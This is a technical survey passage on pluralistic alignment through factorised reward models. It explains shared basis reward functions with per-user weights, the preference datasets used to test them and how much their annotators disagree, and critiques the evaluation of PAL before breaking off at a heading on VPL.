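# Pluralistic alignment through shared reward functions and per-user weights: methods and evidence on new users

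## How shared reward functions can serve users who disagree

Reward factorisation is a way to fit a language model to people who want different things from it. Developers usually train a model towards a single score derived from many people's choices. Reward factorisation instead uses a few scoring functions shared by all users, and gives each user a short list of weights that set how much each function counts. A new user then only has to make enough choices to estimate their weights. The approach is part of pluralistic alignment, a wider effort to make AI systems represent disagreement among people instead of averaging it away. It is still an open question whether the personal weights predict anything that one well-fitted shared score does not.

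### From comparisons to a reward

Reward functions are learned from preference comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. People can recognise a good response far more easily than they can write down what makes it good. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason developers moved from writing specifications to learning from judgments.

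A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, r(x,y). Nobody can show the network the true numbers, because the data contain only choices, so its designers need an assumption that links rewards to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. On this model the chance that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

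P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here σ is the logistic function. A reward difference of zero gives a chance of 0.50, a difference of one gives 0.73 and a difference of two gives 0.88. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response doesn't change these chances, so a reward has meaning only relative to other rewards for the same prompt.

To fit the network, developers adjust its parameters until the choices in the data become as probable as possible. For each comparison, write y⁺ for the response the person chose and y⁻ for the other one. The fitting loss is the sum over all comparisons of

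log(1 + exp(−(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻))))

which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the choice. A comparison that the model ranks correctly by a margin of two adds 0.13 to the loss, and one that it ranks wrongly by the same margin adds 2.13. When the sum runs over the comparisons of all users together, the result is a pooled reward model, which papers on the subject usually label BT. It differs from a base reward model, an off-the-shelf network that someone else trained earlier and that researchers use unchanged.

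Halpern and colleagues show what happens when one reward model is fitted to the pooled comparisons of people who disagree. In an idealised case, with unlimited comparisons and a reward that can take any value for any response, the model ranks responses by their Borda score (named after the voting rule), which is the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. This ranking favours responses that most people find acceptable over those that some people love and others dislike. That may be a sensible compromise when everyone has to share one answer, but a chatbot can give each person a different one, so the compromise serves some users worse than necessary. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question on which 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other.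 Always giving the majority's choice fails 49% of users every time, and mixing the two in proportion fails everybody about half the time.

A finished reward model can steer a language model in two ways. One is further training, in which the developer looks for the version π of the language model that maximises

average reward − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here π_base is the model before this training, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's response probabilities have moved from the old ones. The number β sets how strongly the reward affects the new model. In the ideal solution, each response's new probability is its old probability times exp(β·r), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1, so small gaps in reward can cause large changes in behaviour. If response A's reward is half a point higher than B's, the odds of producing A over B rise by a factor of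 1.6 with β = 1 and 148 with β = 10.

The other way is best-of-N, in which the language model generates N responses to the prompt and the system returns the one with the highest reward. This doesn't change the language model, so users with different rewards can share one set of candidates, and only the ranking differs. Barreto and colleagues tested their personal rewards this way, with up to 40 candidates per prompt. The drawbacks are that every answer requires N generations, and that the system can only return a response that suits the user if the candidates include one.

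### Which kind of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) introduced the terms this literature uses for three meanings of "pluralistic". An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question, where an answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive or if it has substantial support in the population. A steerably pluralistic model can take on a stated perspective, such as a value, a school of thought or the outlook of a group, and answer consistently with it. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer to a question as often as a reference population would.

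*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) applies three kinds of pluralism to the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton-pluralistic response presents the case for broad expansion, for expansion with exemptions, and for leaving access as it is. A steerable model told to prioritize access for people with limited mobility reasons from that priority. If half the residents want broad expansion, a distributionally pluralistic model recommends it in half of its answers.

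Sorensen and colleagues suspected that standard alignment training reduces distributional pluralism, and they found some support for this. They compared several pretrained models with their aligned versions on multinational survey questions, measuring how far each model's distribution of answers was from that of human respondents. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance to US respondents grew from 0.36 before alignment to 0.52 after it, where zero means identical distributions. The distance also grew for nearly every other pair of models.

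Per-user weights do not address that problem directly. They address steerability, with each user as a perspective to steer towards, so *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes personalisation as a form of steerable pluralism and personalised reward models as one method for it. Wu and Bodhwani take a stricter view, treating personalisation as related to pluralistic alignment but separate from it, because accurate predictions for individuals do not establish coverage of a population. Their objection seems right. A system could rank every pair of responses as each of its users would and still never generate a view held by a tenth of the public. High accuracy with personal weights is therefore evidence that a system can adapt to its users, but any claim about a whole society also needs a defined sample of that society.

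In the roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues also propose benchmarks that test whether a model can follow different trade-offs between objectives, for instance a weighted sum w₁o₁ + … + wₙoₙ. This is closely related to reward factorisation, except that the objectives are named beforehand, while in reward factorisation both the objectives and the weights have to be learned only from people's choices.

### The factorised reward

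The reward of user u is a weighted sum of K shared functions:

r_u(x,y) = w_u · φ(x,y) = w_u1·φ_1(x,y) + … + w_uK·φ_K(x,y)

The φ_k are the basis reward functions, which all users share. In practice they are the K outputs of one neural network. The list w_u holds user u's K weights. Substituting r_u for r in the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that user u prefers A to B. Researchers fit the basis functions and the weights together, with the same loss as before, on data that record who made each choice. Three groups published this architecture within weeks of one another in 2025: Barreto and colleagues; Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, whose method is called PReF; and Bose, Xiong and colleagues, in *LoRe*.

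In this example, one basis function measures concision and the other measures warmth. Response A scores two points higher than response B on concision and one point lower on warmth, so φ(x,A) − φ(x,B) is (2, −1). Maya cares mostly about concision, with weights of 0.8 for concision and 0.2 for warmth, while Tom cares mostly about warmth. For Maya, the difference in reward is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4. The other rows are calculated the same way.

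| | Weights (concision, warmth) | Reward of A minus reward of B | Chance of preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | (0.8, 0.2) | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| Tom | (0.2, 0.8) | −0.4 | 0.40 |
| Pooled model, for both | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.62 |

The pooled model understates Maya's preference and reverses Tom's. If it must predict a single response for each of them, it predicts A for both, which is right for 80% of Maya's choices and 40% of Tom's, an average of 60%. The personal rewards predict A for Maya and B for Tom, which is right 80% and 60% of the time, an average of 70%. Barreto and colleagues prove more generally that a predictor that can use the chooser's identity is never less accurate on average than one that must make the same prediction for everyone, provided it has each person's true choice probabilities.

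Two features of the example matter for interpreting the experiments. First, even the correct weights predict only 70% of choices, because Maya and Tom each sometimes choose differently when they see the same pair again. The highest possible accuracy is therefore below 100%, often well below. Second, personal weights improve accuracy only where they reverse the pooled model's ranking of a pair. If the weights sum to one, a user prefers A whenever the weight on concision exceeds one third. Someone with weights of 0.4 on concision and 0.6 on warmth values warmth more, but still chooses A, as the pooled model predicts, with probability 0.55. People can therefore differ a good deal in their values even when personalisation adds little accuracy.

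The weights in the example are non-negative and sum to one. Bose and colleagues impose this simplex constraint, as does *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026). The constraint lets the weights be read as shares, but if A scores higher than B on every basis function, the model cannot represent a user who prefers B. Barreto and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues allow negative weights, so a user can actively dislike what a basis function measures. Names such as "concision" are used in the example only for convenience. Training returns K unlabelled functions, and because different combinations of functions and weights can produce the same rewards, a single function need not correspond to any trait a person would recognise.

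### An idea from film recommendations

The same arithmetic was used before language models in collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the tastes of many other people. Collaborative filtering became widely known through the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings that ended in 2009 with a $1 million award. The contest data form a table with 480,189 rows for users and 17,770 columns for films. Netflix supplied about 100 million ratings, which fill little more than 1% of the cells, and contestants had to predict ratings in the rest.

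The empty cells can't be filled in without some assumption, because they could contain anything. The assumption that worked is that the full table has low rank, meaning that every user's row is a weighted mixture of the same few rows. Filling in the table under this assumption is called low-rank matrix completion. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) describes the result in terms that apply almost unchanged to reward functions. Each film has a position on a few factors, which may be interpretable (such as depth of character development or quirkiness) or not, and each user has a matching list of numbers for how much that user likes films high on each factor.

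Comparisons can replace ratings. *Preference Completion* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) fits a low-rank table of scores to users' choices between pairs of items. For the Bradley–Terry case with d₁ users, d₂ items and rank r, it finds that about r(1 + d₂/d₁) comparisons per user are necessary, and sufficient up to logarithmic factors. It puts the number needed to model each user separately at about r·d₂·log(d₂). With a thousand users, a thousand items and rank five, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the shared model needs 10 comparisons per user and separate models need 5,000.

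These guarantees do not transfer directly to language models. A film keeps its column in the table and collects ratings from thousands of people, whereas a chatbot's response may appear only once. Bose and colleagues point out that a table with a column for every possible text could not be written down. Reward factorisation therefore uses the network φ to compute the item's side of the factorisation from the text, which allows it to score responses nobody has seen before. Unlike the film table, however, the network may capture the wrong features of the text, and no choice of weights can then repair the reward.

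### What a new user has to supply

Once the basis functions exist, adding a new user requires learning only K weights, or K − 1 under the simplex constraint, where the last weight follows from the others. Maya and Tom need one number each. Shenfeld and colleagues saw little improvement beyond six basis functions on one of their datasets. A separate reward model for each user has many more values to learn. The smallest version keeps a pretrained network fixed and learns only a final linear layer on top of its embedding, the vector of numbers that represents a prompt and response. In the set-up of Bose and colleagues, that vector has 4,096 entries, so the layer has 4,096 values to learn. Retraining all of the small network that Shenfeld and colleagues used would mean learning about half a billion values. In their experiments, where language models simulated most of the users, separate models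 needed about 25 times as much data per user to match the factorised reward.

Fitting the new user's weights is also computationally easy. With φ fixed, it reduces to logistic regression, a convex problem, so the fitting procedure cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. But the fitted weights can be badly wrong when the user has made few comparisons. Suppose Maya has compared only A and B, and her weights must satisfy the simplex constraint. If she picks A, the best-fitting weights are (1, 0). One time in five she will pick B, and then the best fit is (0, 1), which describes a user who cares only about warmth. The model would then give her a 0.27 chance of preferring A, when the true chance is 0.80. The pooled model's estimate of 0.62 would be much closer. A factorised model can therefore do worse than a pooled one in practice, even though it contains the pooled model as the special case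 in which all users have the same weights. More comparisons, or a penalty on extreme weights, reduce this risk.

### Seen and unseen users

Tests of these methods follow a common protocol, which Bose and colleagues set out formally. Researchers divide the users into seen and unseen groups, then train the basis functions on the seen users' comparisons while fitting those users' weights. Next, they freeze the basis functions and fit weights for each unseen user from a small number of comparisons, about four to fifty in the experiments of Bose and colleagues. This step is called few-shot adaptation. They use each unseen user's remaining comparisons to measure held-out pairwise accuracy, which is the share of those comparisons in which the model gives the higher reward to the response the user chose, with 50% expected from guessing.

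Accuracy on seen users measures only whether the model can predict new choices by people in its training data. Barreto and colleagues call this intra-user generalisation, and they call success with people outside the training data inter-user generalisation. A model can do well on the first and badly on the second, for example if it learns basis functions that fit the quirks of its training annotators. Shenfeld and colleagues test new users on new prompts, so that familiarity with a prompt cannot help. The data range from the choices of paid annotators to those of simulated users whose tastes the researchers invented, and a high score means less when the simulation builds in the structure that the method assumes.

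A factorised model can beat a base reward model without learning anything about individuals, because any model fitted to the dataset can learn tastes that all its annotators share. A pooled reward model can learn these too, and it makes the same predictions for every unseen user without needing any comparisons from them. An accuracy gain is therefore evidence for the personal weights only if it is measured against a pooled model that the researchers fitted equally well, on the same comparisons and with a network of similar capacity.

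## The preference datasets and how much their annotators disagree

Personal weights can improve on a well-fitted pooled reward model only where people's preferences differ and those preferences are stable enough to learn from a few choices per person. Researchers have mostly tested reward factorisation on five datasets, which differ a good deal in how much such disagreement they contain. People made the choices in PRISM, Reddit TL;DR and Community Alignment, while AI models simulated the users in PersonalLLM and Attributes.

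### Choices by people

PRISM has the most varied annotators. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through an online research platform. Each participant completed a survey about their background and values, then held about six conversations with language models, writing all the prompts themselves: two on any subject, two on something important to them, and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-rated model then continued the conversation alone, offering two answers at each turn. Researchers convert the ratings into comparisons by treating the higher-rated answer as the chosen one. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the slider adds some noise. The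 later comparisons are also harder to judge, because both answers come from the same model and their ratings differ less.

PRISM contains little data about each person. Bose and colleagues set aside half of each person's conversations for testing, which left about four comparisons for fitting an unseen user's weights. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues prepared the data differently in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) and had a median of 15 comparisons per person in the test set alone. Two papers reporting results on PRISM may therefore have used quite different amounts of data about each user.

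Reddit TL;DR contains far more data about far fewer people. Its comparisons come from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), for which workers read a Reddit post and chose the better of two summaries. Bose and colleagues dropped workers with fewer than 50 labels, which left 40 workers with about 4,000 labelled pairs each. They used half of these workers as unseen users, so each test on new users covers only 20 people. The original researchers also measured workers' accuracy by how often they agreed with the researchers' own preferences, so workers who tried to meet that standard would have shown less of their own taste.

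The Community Alignment dataset has many annotators and a fair amount of data about each. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected 233,319 choices from 3,603 annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The median annotator made 67 choices, against 19 in PRISM. Each time, the annotator chose one of four answers, which yields up to three pairs because the chosen answer beats each of the others. Eldagla and colleagues kept English-language data from annotators with at least 50 usable pairs and sampled 200 of these people, who had a median of 225 pairs each. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten annotators judged the same set of answers.

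Zhang and colleagues also changed how the candidate answers were written, because answers that models generate independently tend to resemble one another. An annotator who would like a religious answer to a question about grief can't show this if all four answers are secular. On a set of everyday prompts, only 15% of four-answer sets contained an answer that reflected traditional values, averaged over the models they tested. When they asked a model to write four answers representing diverse values, the share rose to 60%.

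A further experiment tested whether the similarity of PRISM's answers affects training. A language model relabelled the original answers according to a chosen value, such as tradition, and other models were fine-tuned on those labels. The fine-tuned models hardly moved towards the value, with win rates close to chance. With more diverse answers, the same procedure gave win rates of about 70–90%. Low disagreement in a dataset like PRISM may therefore partly reflect similar answers rather than similar people. Community Alignment's annotators, by contrast, probably disagree more than they would over an ordinary chatbot's answers.

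### When no two people judge the same pair

PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so each comparison has a single judge. This makes differences between people hard to separate from differences between prompts. Suppose Maya asks how to fill in a tax form and picks the shorter answer, while Tom asks how to console a friend and picks the warmer one. Their choices may reflect personal taste, or nearly everybody may want short answers about tax forms and warm answers about grief. If nearly everybody does, a single reward r(x,y), which takes the prompt into account, can predict both choices without personal weights. Asking Tom to judge Maya's pair would test this directly.

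The confusion can also affect tests on held-out comparisons. If Maya mostly asks about tax, weights fitted to her first few choices will help predict her later ones even if she has the same tastes as everyone else, because the weights reflect her usual topic. A pooled model that had learned how the topic affects people's choices would predict them just as well. Conversely, when certain people ask certain questions, a pooled model can learn some of their personal tastes from the topic.

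Kirk and colleagues found that topics in PRISM vary with who is asking. Older participants, for example, discussed elections and travel more than younger ones. Of all the associations they examined between topics and demographic groups, 11% were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. They also found clusters of nearly identical prompts from different people, including one on whether God exists with seven religious and seven irreligious participants. Ratings still differed within such clusters, which is some evidence of real differences between people, although the participants didn't all see the same answers.

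Researchers disagree about how serious the missing overlap is. Shenfeld and colleagues say it makes the learning problem ill-posed, meaning the data do not determine a unique solution. Bose and colleagues fit basis functions to PRISM's human choices anyway. This can work if the network recognises the same quality, such as concision, in texts on different subjects, and if a person's weights stay the same across subjects. Without overlap, researchers cannot use PRISM to check the second assumption directly.

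### Simulated users

Shenfeld and colleagues got the overlap they needed by using language models instead of people. For their Attributes dataset, they defined seven attributes with two opposite traits each, such as formal and informal, and gave every simulated user one trait from each of two attributes. There are 21 pairs of attributes and four combinations of traits for each pair, which makes 84 users. OpenAI's GPT-4o played each user, with an instruction that named the user's two preferred traits, and all 84 users judged the same 100 pairs of answers.

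Shenfeld and colleagues also made a synthetic version of PRISM. It keeps the participants' profiles and a selection of controversial prompts, but a language model rewrote answers to suit particular users, and GPT-4o judged each pair of answers as 50 different participants. Their reported results for predicting preferences on PRISM are therefore about simulated choices.

*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) collected eight answers to each of 10,402 prompts and scored them all with ten existing reward models. A simulated user's reward is a weighted sum of the ten scores. The weights are non-negative, sum to one and come from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α sets how evenly they are spread. If two reward models are drawn independently, with a user's weights as the probabilities, the chance that both draws give the same model averages (1 + α)/(1 + 10α) across users. This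 is 0.99 for α = 0.001, 0.92 for α = 0.01 and 0.55 for α = 0.1, compared with 0.10 for equal weights. Even at α = 0.1, which Bose and colleagues call near uniform, a typical simulated user's reward depends mainly on one or two reward models.

The experimenters therefore decide how much their users disagree. *PAFO* (2026), a later paper on personalised reward models, sets α to 0.001 to make users differ more. The size of any gain from personalisation on PersonalLLM depends on this setting and can't be carried over to human users.

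Zollo and colleagues checked their simulated users against some outside evidence. An answer won a majority of these users' votes on only about half of the prompts, compared with close to 90% when the researchers asked a reward model to judge in the role of various described people. On opinion-survey questions, the simulated population scored 0.839 for similarity to the US public, where 1 means identical distributions of answers, which was higher than any language model scored in the original survey study. But a population can match the public as a whole even if none of its members resembles a real person, and the researchers do not claim that their users are faithful models of people.

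PersonalLLM is also circular as a test of reward factorisation. Its users' rewards are weighted sums of ten basis functions by construction, and in the experiments of Bose and colleagues the users always choose the answer with the higher reward. Success therefore shows that a method can recover this structure from choices without noise, which is a useful check because a method that failed would be unlikely to work on people. It doesn't show that human preferences have this structure, or how many comparisons a less consistent human would have to make. Attributes is less circular because GPT-4o's choices need not follow a weighted sum, but the researchers wrote its answers to differ on the same traits that define its users.

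| Dataset | Who chooses | Choices per person | Do several judge the same pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people | 19 (median) | No |
| Reddit TL;DR | 40 workers with at least 50 labels | About 4,000 (mean) | Researchers re-judged some pairs |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 people | 67 (median) | At least ten people for 2,582 prompts |
| PersonalLLM | Simulated users, each a mix of ten reward models | Set by the experimenter | If the experimenter wants |
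| Attributes | 84 users played by GPT-4o | 100 | All 84 |

### The ceiling for a pooled model

Suppose that 90% of people prefer answer A on one prompt, 70% on a second and 50% on a third. A pooled model does best by predicting the more popular answer each time. Its average accuracy is then 70%, and more data or computing power can't raise it. Whether personal weights can recover any of the other 30 percentage points depends on why people chose differently.

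The table below compares three cases that a pooled model would not distinguish. In the first, everybody has a favourite and always picks it. In the second, everyone picks A 90% of the time on the first prompt, and each person picks their own favourite 80% of the time on the other two. In the third, people do not differ, so everyone chooses A with the same probability.

| Share choosing A | Best pooled model | Best personal model, always consistent | Best personal model, partly consistent | Best personal model, no personal differences |
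|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 70% | 70% | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| Average | 70% | 100% | 83% | 70% |

So personalisation could add anywhere from 0 to 30 points, and the shares alone are not enough to tell how much. Even a perfectly stable preference helps only if the model can predict it from the user's other choices. If half of all users want poems to rhyme, but this is unrelated to their other choices, the model can't use a new user's comparisons on other subjects to predict whether they want rhyme.

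A pooled model can still represent how divided people are. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if 90%, 70% or 50% of people prefer one answer to another, the difference in reward is 2.20, 0.85 or 0. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes this as disagreement shrinking the margin between two answers. The smaller margin makes the predicted probabilities more accurate, but it doesn't show who prefers which answer, so it can't raise the share of correct predictions.

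### Agreement between people and with oneself

How often people agree gives a rough estimate of these ceilings. If a share m of people choose the more popular of two answers, two randomly chosen people agree with probability m² + (1 − m)². When agreement averages a over many pairs of answers, the best possible pooled accuracy is between a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. It equals a if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the upper bound if people split in the same proportion on every pair.

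*Learning to summarize from human feedback* estimates that workers agreed with the researchers on 73% of the comparisons used to train its reward model. If the researchers count as typical annotators, the pooled ceiling is between 73% and 84%. The researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, and on about 95% when they discussed the comparisons. People seldom give up a real preference after a short conversation, so the rise to 95% suggests that many of the initial disagreements came from overlooked details or different readings of the task. But discussion also puts some pressure on people to agree.

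PRISM has no comparable agreement rate because its annotators share no pairs. The closest figure Kirk and colleagues give is that, in the US sample, the most popular model would be a person's first choice only 45% of the time when shown with three others. This figure reflects differences in taste, but also the fact that each model answers some prompts better than others. Zhang and colleagues avoided the second effect in a separate survey of 15,000 people, who chose among fixed answers to 60 prompts. On two broad dimensions of values, most people's choices averaged out near the middle, but a substantial proportion in every country leaned clearly towards each combination of values.

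How accurately a personal model can predict someone's choices depends on how consistently that person chooses, which researchers have measured much less than agreement between annotators. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 choices after three days without seeing their earlier answers. Each choice was between two responses to one of their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. They chose the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

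The same formula, applied to two occasions instead of two people, puts the ceiling for a perfect personal model between 68% and 80%. This range is rough because, with only 75 choices, the true rate of repetition could easily be ten points higher or lower. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a change, so people who have to pick a side might look somewhat more consistent. Still, a held-out accuracy of 70% on human data may not be far from the best achievable. The gap between the personal and pooled ceilings is the most that personal weights could add to a perfect pooled model's accuracy. Estimating it requires both kinds of agreement on the same pairs, and the figures here can't simply be subtracted because they come from different tasks.

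### Taste, ambiguity and noise

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, classifies disagreement by whether it comes from the item, the task or the annotator, and separately by whether it is systematic or random. The second distinction matters more for personal weights. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of when Malaysia became independent. The answer could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Although this disagreement comes from an ambiguous question, personal weights could capture it as they would a difference in taste if annotators from Sabah reliably chose 1963, but not if each annotator took whichever meaning came to mind first.

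In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many annotations are not preferences in the usual sense. Some people answer only because the task requires an answer, and others form an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out. The researchers found systematic inconsistency in the two datasets they studied, one of which was PRISM. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Removing any group of annotators would flip some close majorities, so this figure probably overstates the effect of inconsistency.

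Even when an annotator's choices are consistent, they may not reveal a preference that a model should serve. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and that each can apply their reading consistently. Per-user weights that capture these readings would predict held-out choices more accurately, though the two people might want the same thing from a chatbot.

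Much of the apparent disagreement between annotators may be indifference between answers. Chua and colleagues gave 20 Malaysian participants prompts with three answers each and let them accept as many answers as they liked. Three participants judged each of the 107 prompts. In 70% of cases, a participant accepted more than one answer. On 79% of prompts, at least two answers each had approval from two or more of the three participants. Chua and colleagues call this hidden consensus because a method that keeps only the top answer discards the others.

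The 79% figure doesn't show that participants agreed on which answers were good, because random acceptance would have produced about the same result. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they rated, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, a given answer would have had a 72% chance of approval from at least two of three judges, and about 80% of prompts would have had two or more such answers. Some of the written reasons that Chua and colleagues quote are sensible, however, and the study does show that people often find several answers acceptable. A forced choice between two acceptable answers is likely to be unstable, which fits the low rate at which participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their slight preferences.

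Researchers often filter such data before training on it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* uses only the comparisons in which a participant called one response much better, which reduces noise. The original release of HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, leaves out items on which annotators strongly disagreed, according to *Diverging Preferences* (2024). That paper's manual analysis of disagreements found causes that included formatting, personal taste and whether a model should refuse a request. A user might well hold steady views on all of these, so leaving out items with strong disagreement can remove the differences that personal weights are meant to capture.

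## PAL and VPL: placing each user in a learned preference space

Papers that propose a new form of reward factorisation usually compare it with two earlier methods, PAL and VPL. Both learn a space of preferences from everyone's choices, then use a few comparisons from each user to place that user in it. PAL, short for pluralistic alignment, fits explicit weights for each user. VPL, or variational preference learning, trains a neural network to predict a user's position from their comparisons. In its original tests on text, each method beat a pooled reward model by a wide margin, but the experimenters had invented the users' tastes. When other groups tested the two methods on choices made by people, almost none of that advantage remained.

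### Ideal points and prototypes

PAL builds on the ideal-point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. Each person has a favourite point in a space of possible responses, and likes a response more the nearer it lies to that point. If a_u is user u's ideal point, the chance that u prefers response A to response B is

σ(dist(B, a_u)² − dist(A, a_u)²)

This is the Bradley–Terry model with minus the squared distance as the reward. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, add two things to it. They learn the space itself, by training a network f that maps texts to points. And they don't let ideal points lie just anywhere. Each one is a mixture of K prototypes p_1, …, p_K that all users share:

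a_u = w_u1·p_1 + … + w_uK·p_K

The weights are non-negative and sum to one, so this is the simplex constraint again.

Suppose only length matters, and the two prototypes lie at 100 and 400 words. If Maya's weights are (0.8, 0.2) and Tom's are (0.2, 0.8), her ideal answer has 160 words and his has 340. Maya then prefers a 200-word answer to one of either 100 or 400 words. A single basis function that rises steadily with length could not express this preference, because it would always rank one of the extremes first. But no choice of weights gives an ideal length of 600 words, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL will not generalise to new users whose ideal points fall outside the region that the prototypes span.

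PAL comes in two variants, written here so that a higher reward is better (the published formulas have the opposite sign):

Variant A: r_u(x,y) = −‖f(x,y) − f(a_u)‖²

Variant B: r_u(x,y) = f(y) · z_u(x), where z_u(x) = w_u1·g_1(x) + … + w_uK·g_K(x)

In variant A the user has one ideal point for all prompts. In variant B the ideal depends on the prompt. Each prototype is now a network g_k that turns a prompt into a direction, and the reward measures how closely the response points in the user's own mixture of these directions. Multiplying out the second formula gives

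r_u(x,y) = w_u1·(f(y)·g_1(x)) + … + w_uK·(f(y)·g_K(x))

This is a factorised reward, with basis functions φ_k(x,y) = f(y)·g_k(x). Variant A has the same form if f is linear, because the difference in reward between two responses is then a weighted average of the differences for each prototype. With length measured in hundreds of words, Maya's reward for 200 words exceeds her reward for 100 words by 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.2. The weighted average of the prototype differences is the same, at 0.8 × (0 − 1) + 0.2 × (9 − 4) = 0.2. If f is a non-linear network, the two calculations no longer agree, so variant A closely resembles reward factorisation but is not an exact case of it.

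Chen and colleagues add new users by few-shot adaptation, fitting each user's weights by gradient descent. Until a new user has made any comparisons, the system can use the average weights of the users seen in training.

### The claim of 36% higher accuracy

Chen and colleagues report that PAL is 36% more accurate than the previous best method on unseen users of Reddit TL;DR. This is a difference in percentage points. PAL scored 91.6%, and P-DPO, an earlier personalised method that trains the language model directly on comparisons, scored 55.3%. P-DPO learns an adjustment for each seen user but treats all unseen users alike, so it used no comparisons from new users, while PAL had ten from each. The gap therefore measures the value of adapting to a user at all and does not show that PAL adapts better than another method would.

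The users' tastes were also artificial. The experiment kept TL;DR's posts and summaries but replaced the workers' choices with a rule about length. Most of the ten seen users always preferred the longer summary, and the rest always preferred the shorter one. For the unseen users, Chen and colleagues took 31 other workers, randomly assigned 70% of them to prefer longer summaries and the rest to prefer shorter ones, and relabelled their comparisons to match. One comparison between summaries of different lengths is therefore enough to identify such a user's preference. A rule that always picked the longer summary would be right about 70% of the time if every user counts equally, well above the baseline's 55%. PAL would beat that rule by about 22 points.

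| Model | Seen users | Unseen users, 10 comparisons each | Unseen users, 100 comparisons each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A, small | 52.9% | 50.1% | 50.4% |
| Variant A, large | 90.0% | 73.4% | 74.4% |
| Variant B, small | 79.5% | 74.9% | 77.8% |
| Variant B, large | 92.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

All four models in the table use two prototypes. The small ones train a two-layer network on top of a frozen language model with 350 million parameters, and the large ones also train the language model. Only the large version of variant B comes near the headline figure. The large version of variant A does almost as well on seen users but scores 17 points lower on new ones, barely better than always picking the longer summary. Using ten times as many comparisons makes little difference for most of the models, as expected when there is only one fact to learn about each person.

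PAL's results on images raise a similar problem. On Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's choices between generated pictures, PAL beat the previous best model by 2.5 points. It used a single prototype, which gave every user the same reward, so the gain came from a better pooled model. Chen and colleagues found that users who judged the same pair of pictures in the training data agreed 94% of the time, which they attributed to the strict instructions given to annotators. They then created disagreement by adding colour filters to the pictures, with one group of users preferring red tones and another blue. In the most divided version, PAL scored 95.2% and a pooled model 75.4%.

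### How many comparisons a new user needs in theory

Chen and colleagues also prove a bound on how much worse PAL does on a new user than it would with the best possible shared parts and exact knowledge of the user's preferences. It covers variant A with a linear f. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

√((D² + D·K²)/N) + √(K/m)

Here D is the length of the embedding, N is the number of seen users, and m is the number of comparisons from the new user. Because of the second term, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to K, the number of prototypes. In an earlier analysis of ideal points without prototypes, the number needed was proportional to D, which is typically in the hundreds or thousands.

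The first term describes the error in the shared parts, and no amount of data from the new user reduces it. One of the embeddings that Chen and colleagues used has 768 entries (D = 768), which keeps the term above one until there are about 590,000 seen users. The loss can't exceed one, so the bound guarantees nothing for any existing preference dataset. Bounds of this type are often far above the actual error, and in simulations with five prototypes, 40 comparisons were enough to bring new users close to the accuracy of seen ones. But the simulated users' ideal points were mixtures of a few prototypes. The estimate of "about K comparisons" is for finding a user's weights once good prototypes exist, and it doesn't show whether they exist for human preferences.

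### VPL: an encoder in place of fitted weights

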